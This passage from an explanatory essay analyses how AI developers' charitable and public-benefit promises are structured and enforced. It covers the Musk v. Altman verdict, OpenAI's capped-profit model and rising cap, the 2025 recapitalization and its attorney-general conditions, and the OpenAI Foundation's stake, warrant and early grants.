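A company can also write its promise into its charter, the legal document that creates it and sets out the rights of its stockholders. In Delaware, the board and then the stockholders must normally vote to change a charter, and the charter can set stricter requirements. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about the company's charter before its public offering, found that changing the terms of the Long-Term Benefit Trust required approval from at least 75% of the board. The writer still worried that a separate agreement, not then public, might offer an easier way to weaken the trust.

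Stockholders can sue when a company breaks its charter, but the people it promised to help generally cannot. A developer could solve this by giving a charity its own class of stock with a right to the promised money. Holders of a class can usually veto changes that harm its rights, so even founders with 50.1% of the general vote could not remove the promise without the charity's consent.

A public benefit purpose is a much looser commitment. Anthropic's public filing describes the balancing of interests as a requirement, while its page about the Long-Term Benefit Trust describes it as something the law permits. Both descriptions are fair, because directors must consider all the interests but have wide freedom in how they weigh them. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if a person of sound judgment could make it, so a board could easily meet it without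 giving anything away.

In Delaware, only stockholders with a minimum stake can sue over how a public benefit corporation (PBC) balances profit against its other duties. For a listed company, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, about 24,000 shares would be enough. For an unlisted company, it is always 2%. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May, which would have made the minimum stake about $17 billion. The public cannot sue under this rule, and the stockholders who can may prefer the profits. Fortune reports that Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks OpenAI's conversion to a PBC did not solve its underlying governance problem.

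A charity has no stockholders, so the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, is usually responsible for enforcing its purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used this power to set conditions on OpenAI's recapitalization. O'Keefe and colleagues note that attorneys general often have little incentive to pursue misused charitable funds. They borrow a solution from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who proposed that a charity's charter name an outside "contract plaintiff" with the right to monitor its managers and sue them. A fund for AI profits could easily adopt this, and enforcement on the public's behalf would then not depend on one official's priorities.

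A charitable trust gives the strongest protection. The trustees must use the property for its charitable purpose and cannot change that purpose merely for convenience. A court can change it if, for example, the original aim has become impossible. If the trustees break their duty, the court can remove them and order the return of the property. But someone first has to prove that the trust exists. A donor who gives money for a charity's general work may not have attached conditions that he can enforce. This was one of the main disputes in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

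### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI set up the for-profit arm the next year. Musk started a rival company, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 and brought the case to federal court that August.

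He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of taking a charity's assets for private gain. OpenAI (2026) told the court in April that four of his original 26 claims were then set for trial: fraud, constructive fraud (gaining an advantage by misleading someone to whom one owes a duty), unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. The verdict covered the last two and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach through its investments.

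Musk and OpenAI disputed from the start whether he had sued within the three-year limit for a claim of breach of charitable trust. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI thought he was far too late, since his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI (2025) asked for judgment on the four claims without a trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case on the time limit because whether Musk had sued in time depended on disputed facts.

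The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Gonzalez Rogers split it in two. A nine-member jury advised her on liability, and she heard evidence on remedies herself. Musk testified for three days. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. Molo questioned Brockman about an old journal entry in which he had called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

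OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk had supported a for-profit arm. They called the suit an attempt to damage a competitor. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Sarah Eddy, one of those lawyers, said in her closing statement that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. If she was right, he would have lost even if he had sued in time.

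Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company. On May 18, the jury reached its verdict while Musk's expert was explaining how he had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. After less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims too late.

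The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying that the evidence was substantial enough that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

### What the court never decided

The jury answered only the first question on its form. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, stress that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission or whether its leaders had enriched themselves. It also did not decide whether Musk's gifts and his messages with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust.

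William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the verdict "substantive" rather than technical. That was fair, because the jurors had to weigh evidence about what Musk knew and when. But Savitt also said they had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", which went further than the verdict, because the jurors had decided only whether Musk sued in time.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk complained that the ruling rewards people who hide a breach for a few years. The law partly addresses this, because the time limit for suing generally does not start to run until the person suing knew or should have known of the wrong. The verdict implies that Musk had noticed the changes at OpenAI well before August 2021, which was three years before he filed. His fear that the ruling sets a precedent for looting charities also seems exaggerated, because a finding about what one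 donor knew does not settle what another donor knew or what a charity may do.

Gradual change is a more serious problem. A nonprofit might create a subsidiary one year, move its staff there the next and loosen a cap on profits several years later. A donor who sues at the first step may be unable to show harm, but by the last step the time limit for suing may have passed. A pledge can reduce this risk by defining exactly what counts as a breach, such as any change to the profit cap, and by requiring the company to notify a named enforcer when one occurs. Attorneys general may have longer to act, and California's has ten years to bring many cases over charitable property.

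Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) quotes him insisting that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but he had just lost the case on that question of timing. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would have a hard time on appeal, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. No court appears to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026. If Musk won an appeal, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had ever held his money in trust.

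## How OpenAI's profit cap and charter were meant to share gains

Whether or not OpenAI held Musk's money in trust, it also made promises to the public. Its 2018 charter said how it would use any influence it gained over AGI. A year later, it capped what investors and employees could take out of the company and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit.

### What the charter promised

OpenAI wrote in the charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, as a lawyer must do for a client. OpenAI expected to need a great deal of money, so it also promised to minimize conflicts of interest among staff and backers that could interfere with broad benefit. The duty covers both money and power but is too general to determine how much of either OpenAI should give up.

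In OpenAI's charter, the commitment under the heading "broadly distributed benefits" is about how people use AGI, although the heading sounds like a promise of money. OpenAI could arguably keep the commitment by selling a useful product cheaply to everyone.

In the same passage, OpenAI pledges not to enable uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". That would clearly rule out helping a general stage a coup. It is less clear whether the pledge limits the power OpenAI itself would gain by controlling AGI, and OpenAI would decide what counts as undue.

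The charter's most unusual promise, which also concerned power, was that OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI wanted to prevent a late race that left no time for safety precautions. In 2019 it added that it was willing to merge with such a project even if its own investors got nothing.

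Few companies have offered to stop competing and help a rival succeed, and doing so could cost OpenAI far more than a large donation. But OpenAI would decide which rivals were safety-conscious enough, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise could also conflict with the charter's pledge to avoid unduly concentrating power. Two leading developers might be more careful working together than racing, but they would hold more power than either did alone.

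### How the capped-profit company worked

The charter gave OpenAI no method for sharing money. OpenAI created one in March 2019 by setting up OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could receive returns up to a limit each negotiated in advance. For first-round investors, the limit was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to agree to lower multiples in later rounds.

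Everything above the limits belonged to the nonprofit. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered Musk's trial for The Verge, report that the nonprofit received a "residual interest" in return for contributing assets to the partnership, which gave it a right to whatever was left after the others were paid. TechCrunch noted in 2019 that the nonprofit would spend this money as it saw fit, so no member of the public had a claim to it.

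The nonprofit controlled the partnership from the start, though it might wait decades for the money. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's obligation to the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, points out that the for-profit company's operating agreement made its duty to the mission contractual.

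These rules could not fully separate investors from directors. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors, and Hoffman sat on the boards of both the nonprofit and Microsoft. The rules also gave the public no say. The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023) describes a board that was "answerable only to itself" and could add or remove directors by majority vote.

### Keeping AGI out of Microsoft's license

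Even with its return capped, Microsoft could profit by selling its own products built on OpenAI's technology. If that technology included an AGI, these sales could be worth far more to Microsoft than any stake in OpenAI. OpenAI therefore licensed Microsoft only technology that fell short of AGI.

Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling this earlier technology when it first invested in July 2019. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular system, and that it would refuse if licensing went against its mission. The 2019 contract defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter, according to Lopatto and Field. The Economist reported that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

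The exclusion therefore protected both money and control, because the board could keep a system from OpenAI's largest investor by declaring it AGI. According to The Economist, OpenAI did not intend AGI to generate a financial return. This is hard to reconcile with the profit cap, since OpenAI expected the enormous profits above the cap to come from building AGI.

The exclusion may not have lasted. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the court that a 2023 update had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Yet in November 2023 The Economist still described the license as covering only "pre-AGI" technology. Molo had the contracts in evidence, so his account is probably closer to the terms, though he was also arguing a case. If he was right, OpenAI's public statements gave readers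 reason to believe in a safeguard that the company had already given up.

### What the nonprofit would have received

Suppose a single investor puts $1 billion into the company at a 100-fold cap, and nobody else has a capped claim. The investor takes the first $100 billion the company ever pays out, and the nonprofit takes the rest.

| Total the company pays out | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives | Nonprofit's share |
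|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $900 billion | 90% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $9.9 trillion | 99% |

Most investors would consider turning $1 billion into $10 billion very successful, but the nonprofit would receive nothing at that level, while it would get nearly all of a $10 trillion return. A profit cap is a variant of the Windfall Clause, but it applies to an investor's total returns over the life of the investment instead of a single year's profit, and it takes 100% of anything above the limit.

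OpenAI had many investors with different caps. The Next Web reports that the University of Michigan invested $20 million with a cap of $2 billion. Microsoft's caps appear in Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous online summary of the court filings.

| Investment | Amount | Limit | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
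| Microsoft, March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |

OpenAI thus lowered the multiples as it made progress, as it had said it would. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", which fits Microsoft's sixfold limit that year. But the sums invested grew faster than the multiples fell. Microsoft could take $60 billion on its 2023 investment alone before the nonprofit received any excess.

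David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay everyone up to their limits. Microsoft's part was $92 billion. According to Ithildin, the company that held employees' stakes had the largest claim and could receive up to $150 billion. The nonprofit had a stake capped at $6.08 billion, in addition to its right to any excess over the limits. That leaves about $27 billion for all the other investors.

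On these figures, the nonprofit would receive about $6 billion of the first $275 billion OpenAI paid out, and everything after that. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would get $231 billion, or 46%. It would get 73% of $1 trillion and 97% of $10 trillion.

Schizer objected that the nonprofit would get only about 2% of the first $275 billion and asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times more important. His percentage leaves out profits above $275 billion, which were the main thing OpenAI had promised. Still, it is the right figure for a reader who doubts that OpenAI will ever make more than that. By that figure, the nonprofit could expect little even if the company were very successful.

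The nonprofit might also have had to wait for its share. The Economist reported that OpenAI could reinvest all its profits until it reached AGI, so it could have gone years without paying anyone, even if it was very profitable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he knew of no grants or full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to GeekWire.

### The argument over a hundredfold cap

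In 2019 OpenAI defended the hundredfold limit on its first investors' returns as "commensurate with the risks in front of us". Those investors could easily have lost everything. Brockman argued that the limit would look small if OpenAI succeeded, because OpenAI would then create far more value than any existing company, with "all but a fraction" of it "returned to the world".

Altman went further, saying that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", borrowing a physics term for everything that anyone could ever reach. He thought this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Both remarks appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, a fierce attack on the later removal of the cap.

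Critics thought the limit was too high to matter. TechCrunch pointed out that an investor who put in $10 million would have to make $1 billion before the cap applied. Some people worried that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups.

The critics were right that the cap would do nothing in ordinary outcomes, because very few investments ever return 100 times the money. But OpenAI had designed it for the rare case in which one does. Early investors in Facebook, for example, made several hundred times their stake when it went public in 2012, so a hundredfold cap would have taken most of their gain.

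Altman gave a clearer explanation of the capped structure in May 2025, when he wanted to abandon it. In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, he wrote that it had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". A dominant developer could earn profits far above the caps, while competition might keep OpenAI's profits below them.

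The cap had one advantage as an answer to concentrated wealth, because it would have taken the most money when OpenAI had captured the most. It would also have changed investors' incentives, since an investor who had reached the limit would gain nothing more if OpenAI rushed out another product. But before that point, investors had the same reason to hurry as the backers of any startup, and OpenAI might make its riskiest decisions long before anyone reached a limit.

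### A cap that rose by 20% a year

In 2023 The Economist reported that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year starting in 2025. OpenAI had announced the original cap, but according to the forum post on the profit cap, the company had not acknowledged this change.

Evidence from Musk's trial confirmed the term. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the company's board a memo that projected a $92 billion return on a $13 billion investment. GeekWire reports that a footnote in the memo stated the 20% annual increase, starting in 2025. Nadella confirmed the figures in court but added that the return could just as easily have been zero.

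It is less certain which caps would rise. Molo applied the increase to Microsoft's whole $92 billion, while Ithildin's summary of the filings applies it only to the $60 billion limit from 2023. After four annual rises, Microsoft's total limit would be about $191 billion on the first reading and $156 billion on the second. If OpenAI made enough to pay Microsoft in full, the increase over $92 billion would come out of the nonprofit's excess, reducing it by $64 billion to $99 billion.

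Over a longer period, the increase could eliminate the excess. Suppose again that an investor has put in $1 billion with a hundredfold cap, and that the company pays out $1 trillion all at once after a delay.

| Annual rises before the payout | Investor's limit | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | $900 billion |
| 4 | $207 billion | $793 billion |
| 8 | $430 billion | $570 billion |
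| 12 | $892 billion | $108 billion |
| 13 | $1.07 trillion | $0 |

Earlier payments would presumably slow this growth by reducing what OpenAI still owed. But because OpenAI had the right to reinvest its profits, it could delay payments for a long time, and under a rising cap the nonprofit would bear much of the cost of that delay.

Investors could fairly ask for the cap to rise somewhat, since inflation erodes a fixed limit and money received later is worth less than money today. But 20% a year goes well beyond that, since American stocks have returned roughly 10% a year over the long run, before inflation. If the cap rose that fast, the nonprofit's share would keep growing only if the total available to pay out grew by more than 20% a year, which no company can sustain indefinitely.

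The rising cap had little time to affect anyone, because OpenAI removed the caps altogether in October 2025, after one annual rise at most.

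## Comparing OpenAI's promise before and after restructuring

When OpenAI removed its profit caps, its nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above them and received ordinary shares in the company. It is hard to tell from OpenAI's announcements whether this was a good trade for the public, because they cover the new terms in much more detail than the old ones.

To audit a promise that a company has replaced, an auditor first lists every right the beneficiaries used to have, including rights over decisions, and then finds what replaced each one, if anything did. The auditor also works out what both versions would pay if the company does badly, does well or becomes one of the richest in history, because terms that are better in one case can be much worse in another.

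### How the plan changed

According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, news broke in September 2024 that Sam Altman planned to take control of OpenAI away from the nonprofit's board. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9. In December OpenAI confirmed the plan. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff and fund work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would keep some shares but have no more say than any other minority shareholder.

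Press reports in January 2025 put that stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calculates that this was 19% of the company at its latest valuation and 9% at the valuation it was then negotiating. In February a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling assets. OpenAI's board refused. Musk had reasons to obstruct a competitor, but his offer made the $30 billion figure harder to defend.

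Former employees, charities and labor groups asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to step in. More than 60 organizations eventually joined the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). They had a precedent from the 1990s, when California required nonprofit health insurers to preserve their charitable assets for the public before becoming for-profit companies. Those deals created independent foundations with their own boards.

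On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons. In February, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit as a defense against Musk's bid. Such powers protect managers from a takeover as well as protecting a mission.

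In the May announcement, OpenAI also said it would remove the profit caps, so the reversal restored some of the nonprofit's control but not its old claim on proceeds. In September, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, put the nonprofit's new stake at more than $100 billion in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*. OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28.

### What replaced each right

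The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and the whole company $500 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises far enough. It announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI, but gave no date for spending the money.

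| | Before the recapitalization | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeds | A small capped stake and all profits above investors' caps | 26% of the shares and a warrant |
| Running the company | The nonprofit's board managed the business | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Mission against profit | The mission came first in every decision | The mission comes first on safety and security, and directors balance interests elsewhere |
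| AGI | The nonprofit would govern it | The Foundation has no separate right over it |
| Helping a rival that is close to AGI | A charter commitment | Still in the charter, which the company must publish, but not in its certificate of incorporation |
| Outside supervision | The attorneys general could act if the charity misused its power | They can still do so, and can also enforce a list of conditions |

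The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors is substantial but poorly suited to controlling individual decisions. The old board managed the business, so it could reject a price, a product or a lobbying campaign. The Foundation's board would now have to dismiss directors over such a matter, unless it raised a safety issue. Not For Private Gain criticizes the failure to put the mission first in lobbying, where a company's commercial interests may conflict with the public's.

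The change over AGI is harder to assess. Not For Private Gain calls the end of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI a "poignant loss", because that right was core to OpenAI's founding goal. Microsoft's license also no longer excludes AGI, though OpenAI had already given up that exclusion if Musk's lawyer described the 2023 contract correctly in court. Transformer reports that under the earlier deal OpenAI could end Microsoft's access by declaring that it had built AGI, and that an independent expert panel must now verify that declaration. Until the panel does so, Microsoft would reportedly keep receiving about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which OpenAI pays before shareholders, including the Foundation, receive anything.

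### The attorneys general's conditions

The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for commitments set out in a memorandum of understanding. Delaware obtained much the same commitments. Under these commitments, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could balance the two.

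The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of the board. The committee's full powers are set out in a September 2024 document that OpenAI had not published when the recapitalization closed, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far "safety and security" extends.

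Under the memorandum, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its mission, sell itself or create most new kinds of stock that can vote for directors. The company must provide research, models and staff free of charge to support the Foundation's work, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation decides.

California gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its own rights. This gives the state time to sue but not a veto. The state may hire experts to examine the transaction at the expense of the Foundation, the charity that controls the company. Members of the Foundation's board must also be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on its mission.

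The memorandum is much easier to enforce than a press statement, because disputes go to a San Francisco court and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum alone. But OpenAI and the attorney general can end it together, and the public cannot enforce it. It also sets no minimum for the Foundation's stake or yearly grants.

Other shareholders can weaken the Foundation's control by voting to remove directors. Removal takes a two-thirds vote, and they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would be needed to pass it, and the Foundation would choose the replacement. An attempt is therefore unlikely to succeed, but a director who resists a profitable decision still has some reason to fear removal.

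### What each version would pay

Let *V* be the total value that OpenAI eventually delivers to all its owners, and *C* the total that investors and employees could receive under their caps. Leaving out its small capped stake, the old nonprofit would get *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was below *C*. The new Foundation gets 0.26*V*. The two are equal when

*V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, or *V* = *C*/0.74.

Above that point the old terms pay more. If *C* is $1 trillion, the point comes at about $1.35 trillion.

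| Total value | Old nonprofit | New Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new terms are plainly better if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company. They are worse by $6.4 trillion in the last row, which is the kind of outcome OpenAI designed the cap for.

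OpenAI has not published *C*, but Musk's expert David Schizer put the caps at $275 billion under the 2023 agreement. With that figure, the old terms would pay more once *V* passed about $372 billion, which is less than OpenAI was worth when it made the exchange. But *C* would have grown as OpenAI raised money. OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in March 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). If those investors had accepted the sixfold cap that Microsoft got in 2023, *C* would have risen by $732 billion, to about $1 trillion.

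The 20% annual increase in the cap could matter even more. If it applied to every investor and OpenAI paid nothing out, a *C* of $1 trillion would reach $7.4 trillion after eleven increases. A 26% stake would then match the old terms even if the company delivered $10 trillion. The old promise was therefore worth most if enormous profits came soon, and could have been worth very little if they came in the 2040s.

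### How the warrant works

The Foundation holds a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI applies this test when the warrant expires, which would be in October 2040, so the Foundation would receive no additional equity if the share price peaked in 2033 and then collapsed.

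The Foundation receives more equity the further the share price is above the fixed level. This fits a common arrangement in which a warrant's holder takes the profit in shares instead of paying cash to exercise it. Suppose a warrant covers 100 shares at $10 each. If the price reaches $11, the warrant is worth $100, or about nine shares. If it reaches $20, the warrant is worth $1,000, or 50 shares. The Foundation would therefore gain very little if the price were just above the tenfold level.

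OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, but the Foundation's finances allow a rough estimate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, presumably the warrant. Under Black-Scholes, the standard formula for pricing options, $26.8 billion would fit a warrant over shares equal to about a tenth of the company if OpenAI's share price has a volatility of 60% a year, or a little over a fifth if the volatility is 40%.

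These are estimates, and the Foundation's accountants may have used another method. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion in 2040 and had issued no other shares, its share price would be 20 times the starting level. By these estimates, the warrant would then raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to between 29% and 33%, worth $2.9 trillion to $3.3 trillion. The stake would have to reach 90% to match the old terms with *C* at $1 trillion.

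*Not For Private Gain* warns that the warrant could bias the Foundation toward speed, including when its safety committee decides whether to release a model. The 15-year test reduces this problem, because a rushed launch that damaged the company would also lower its share price in 2040. Still, the committee belongs to the Foundation, which would lose money if caution kept the share price below the target.

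### What dilution does

Each time OpenAI sells new shares, the Foundation owns a smaller part of the company. In March 2026, investors paid $122 billion for about 14% of OpenAI, which was worth $852 billion after the sale. If the Foundation bought none of these shares and OpenAI issued no others, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%. OpenAI does not appear to have published the current percentage. *The Energy Mag*'s "OpenAI Secures $110 Billion in New Funding to Fuel Global AI Scaling" valued the Foundation's stake at more than $180 billion when the first part of the round was announced in February, which fits a stake of around 21% or 22%.

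The Foundation's stake was worth about $190 billion both before and after dilution: 26% of $730 billion before the new money came in, and 22.3% of $852 billion afterward. But dilution reduced the Foundation's claim on future growth. At a total value of $10 trillion, it would now receive $2.2 trillion instead of $2.6 trillion, before counting the warrant.

Fundraising would also have reduced what the old nonprofit stood to receive, since each new investor would have been paid up to a cap before it. But a capped investor's claim stops growing at the cap, apart from any annual increase in it, while a shareholder's percentage stays the same however much the company is worth.

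The Foundation's control does not shrink in the same way, because its right to appoint directors comes from a special class of stock, Class N, and the California Attorney General's memorandum sets no minimum stake for keeping that right. The Foundation could apparently own 5% of OpenAI and still choose the company's board, much as Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their stock and keep their votes.

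### Was it a theft or a good trade?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, called the restructuring potentially the largest theft in human history. He argues that the nonprofit held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion once those interests were counted, and accepted about a quarter of the shares in exchange. Investors' valuations would have been a poor guide to the value of the nonprofit's interests, because investors were pricing their own capped claims, not the profits above the caps.

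"Theft" is too strong a word for an exchange that two attorneys general reviewed. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze it, and California conditioned its consent on the terms being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. OpenAI says the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the deal unanimously. But nearly all of that board's members were about to join the new company's board, and the public has not seen the figures the regulators relied on.

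OpenAI argues that a share of a company that can raise money is worth more than a claim on profits that never arrive. Taylor said the recapitalization would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required. Funding terms provide good evidence that investors cared about the restructuring. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, which could be cut to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Five months after the recapitalization, OpenAI closed its $122 billion round.

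This doesn't show that the caps would have left the nonprofit with nothing. Microsoft invested $13 billion under the caps, and even SoftBank's reduced round would have been one of the largest in history. Uncapped shares were the most attractive thing OpenAI could sell, but it might instead have raised less money or offered new investors higher caps.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose *C* is $1 trillion, and OpenAI will end up worth either $500 billion or $10 trillion. If the larger outcome has a 2% chance, both sets of terms are worth about $180 billion to the nonprofit on average. If the chance is higher, the old terms are worth more. So someone who thinks OpenAI has a real chance of building AGI and keeping much of the profit should think the nonprofit gave up a great deal.

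If the extra capital raises that chance to 10%, the new terms are worth $377 billion on average. The old terms would be worth the same if the chance under the caps were about 4.2%. OpenAI's defense therefore works if the caps would have cut its chance by more than half, which is possible but far from obvious. The calculation leaves out the annual increase in the caps, which would favor the new terms, and later dilution, which would favor the old ones.

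Even if OpenAI is right that more capital will make the Foundation richer, that capital also makes the company more powerful. Someone worried about concentrated power could reasonably prefer a poorer nonprofit and a smaller company.

Not For Private Gain considers the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan, mainly because the nonprofit kept its power over safety decisions and its right to appoint directors. It thinks the shares and warrant are unlikely to come close to the expected value of the old rights, though it would be pleased if they did. This mixed judgment seems about right. The campaign compared the deal with both OpenAI's previous structure and the 2024 plan it nearly adopted, and the attorneys general look much more successful by the second comparison.

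### What the Foundation has given

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It gave about $41 million that year to more than 200 organizations, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had owned its new shares for only two months. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that OpenAI's grants were $7.5 million in 2024, so giving grew more than fivefold in a year.

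If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, it would have to spend at least 5% of its assets each year, or more than $8 billion. The rule does not apply because it is legally a public charity. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a large California grant maker, called the first grants "an embarrassingly small amount". One recipient, the community organizing network PICO California, got $450,000 with few conditions and planned to keep campaigning with Eyes on OpenAI despite the grant.

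In March 2026, Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. The money would go to medical research, the effects of AI on jobs, AI resilience and community programs, and some of it would count toward the $25 billion commitment. At $1 billion a year, that commitment would take 25 years to fulfill. *$1 billion is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that everyone should find this rate far too low for an endowment of more than $150 billion.

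The Foundation has roughly kept to its schedule. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on its tax filing. At that pace it would approve about $1.5 billion a year, a little under 1% of its holdings at the end of 2025.

The Foundation has decent reasons to start slowly. In March it was still hiring its senior staff and looking for an executive director, and a new organization that tried to give away $8 billion in its first year would waste much of it. A weaker reason is that nearly all its wealth is in shares of an unlisted company. OpenAI's employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares to investors in October 2025, so the Foundation could presumably find buyers too.

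The OpenAI Foundation has gained so far by waiting to sell its shares, because their price has risen, but waiting also leaves its whole endowment exposed to one company. Eyes on OpenAI wants the Foundation to sell some shares and diversify, which would protect future grants if AI stocks fell. The Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors.

### Directors who sit on both boards

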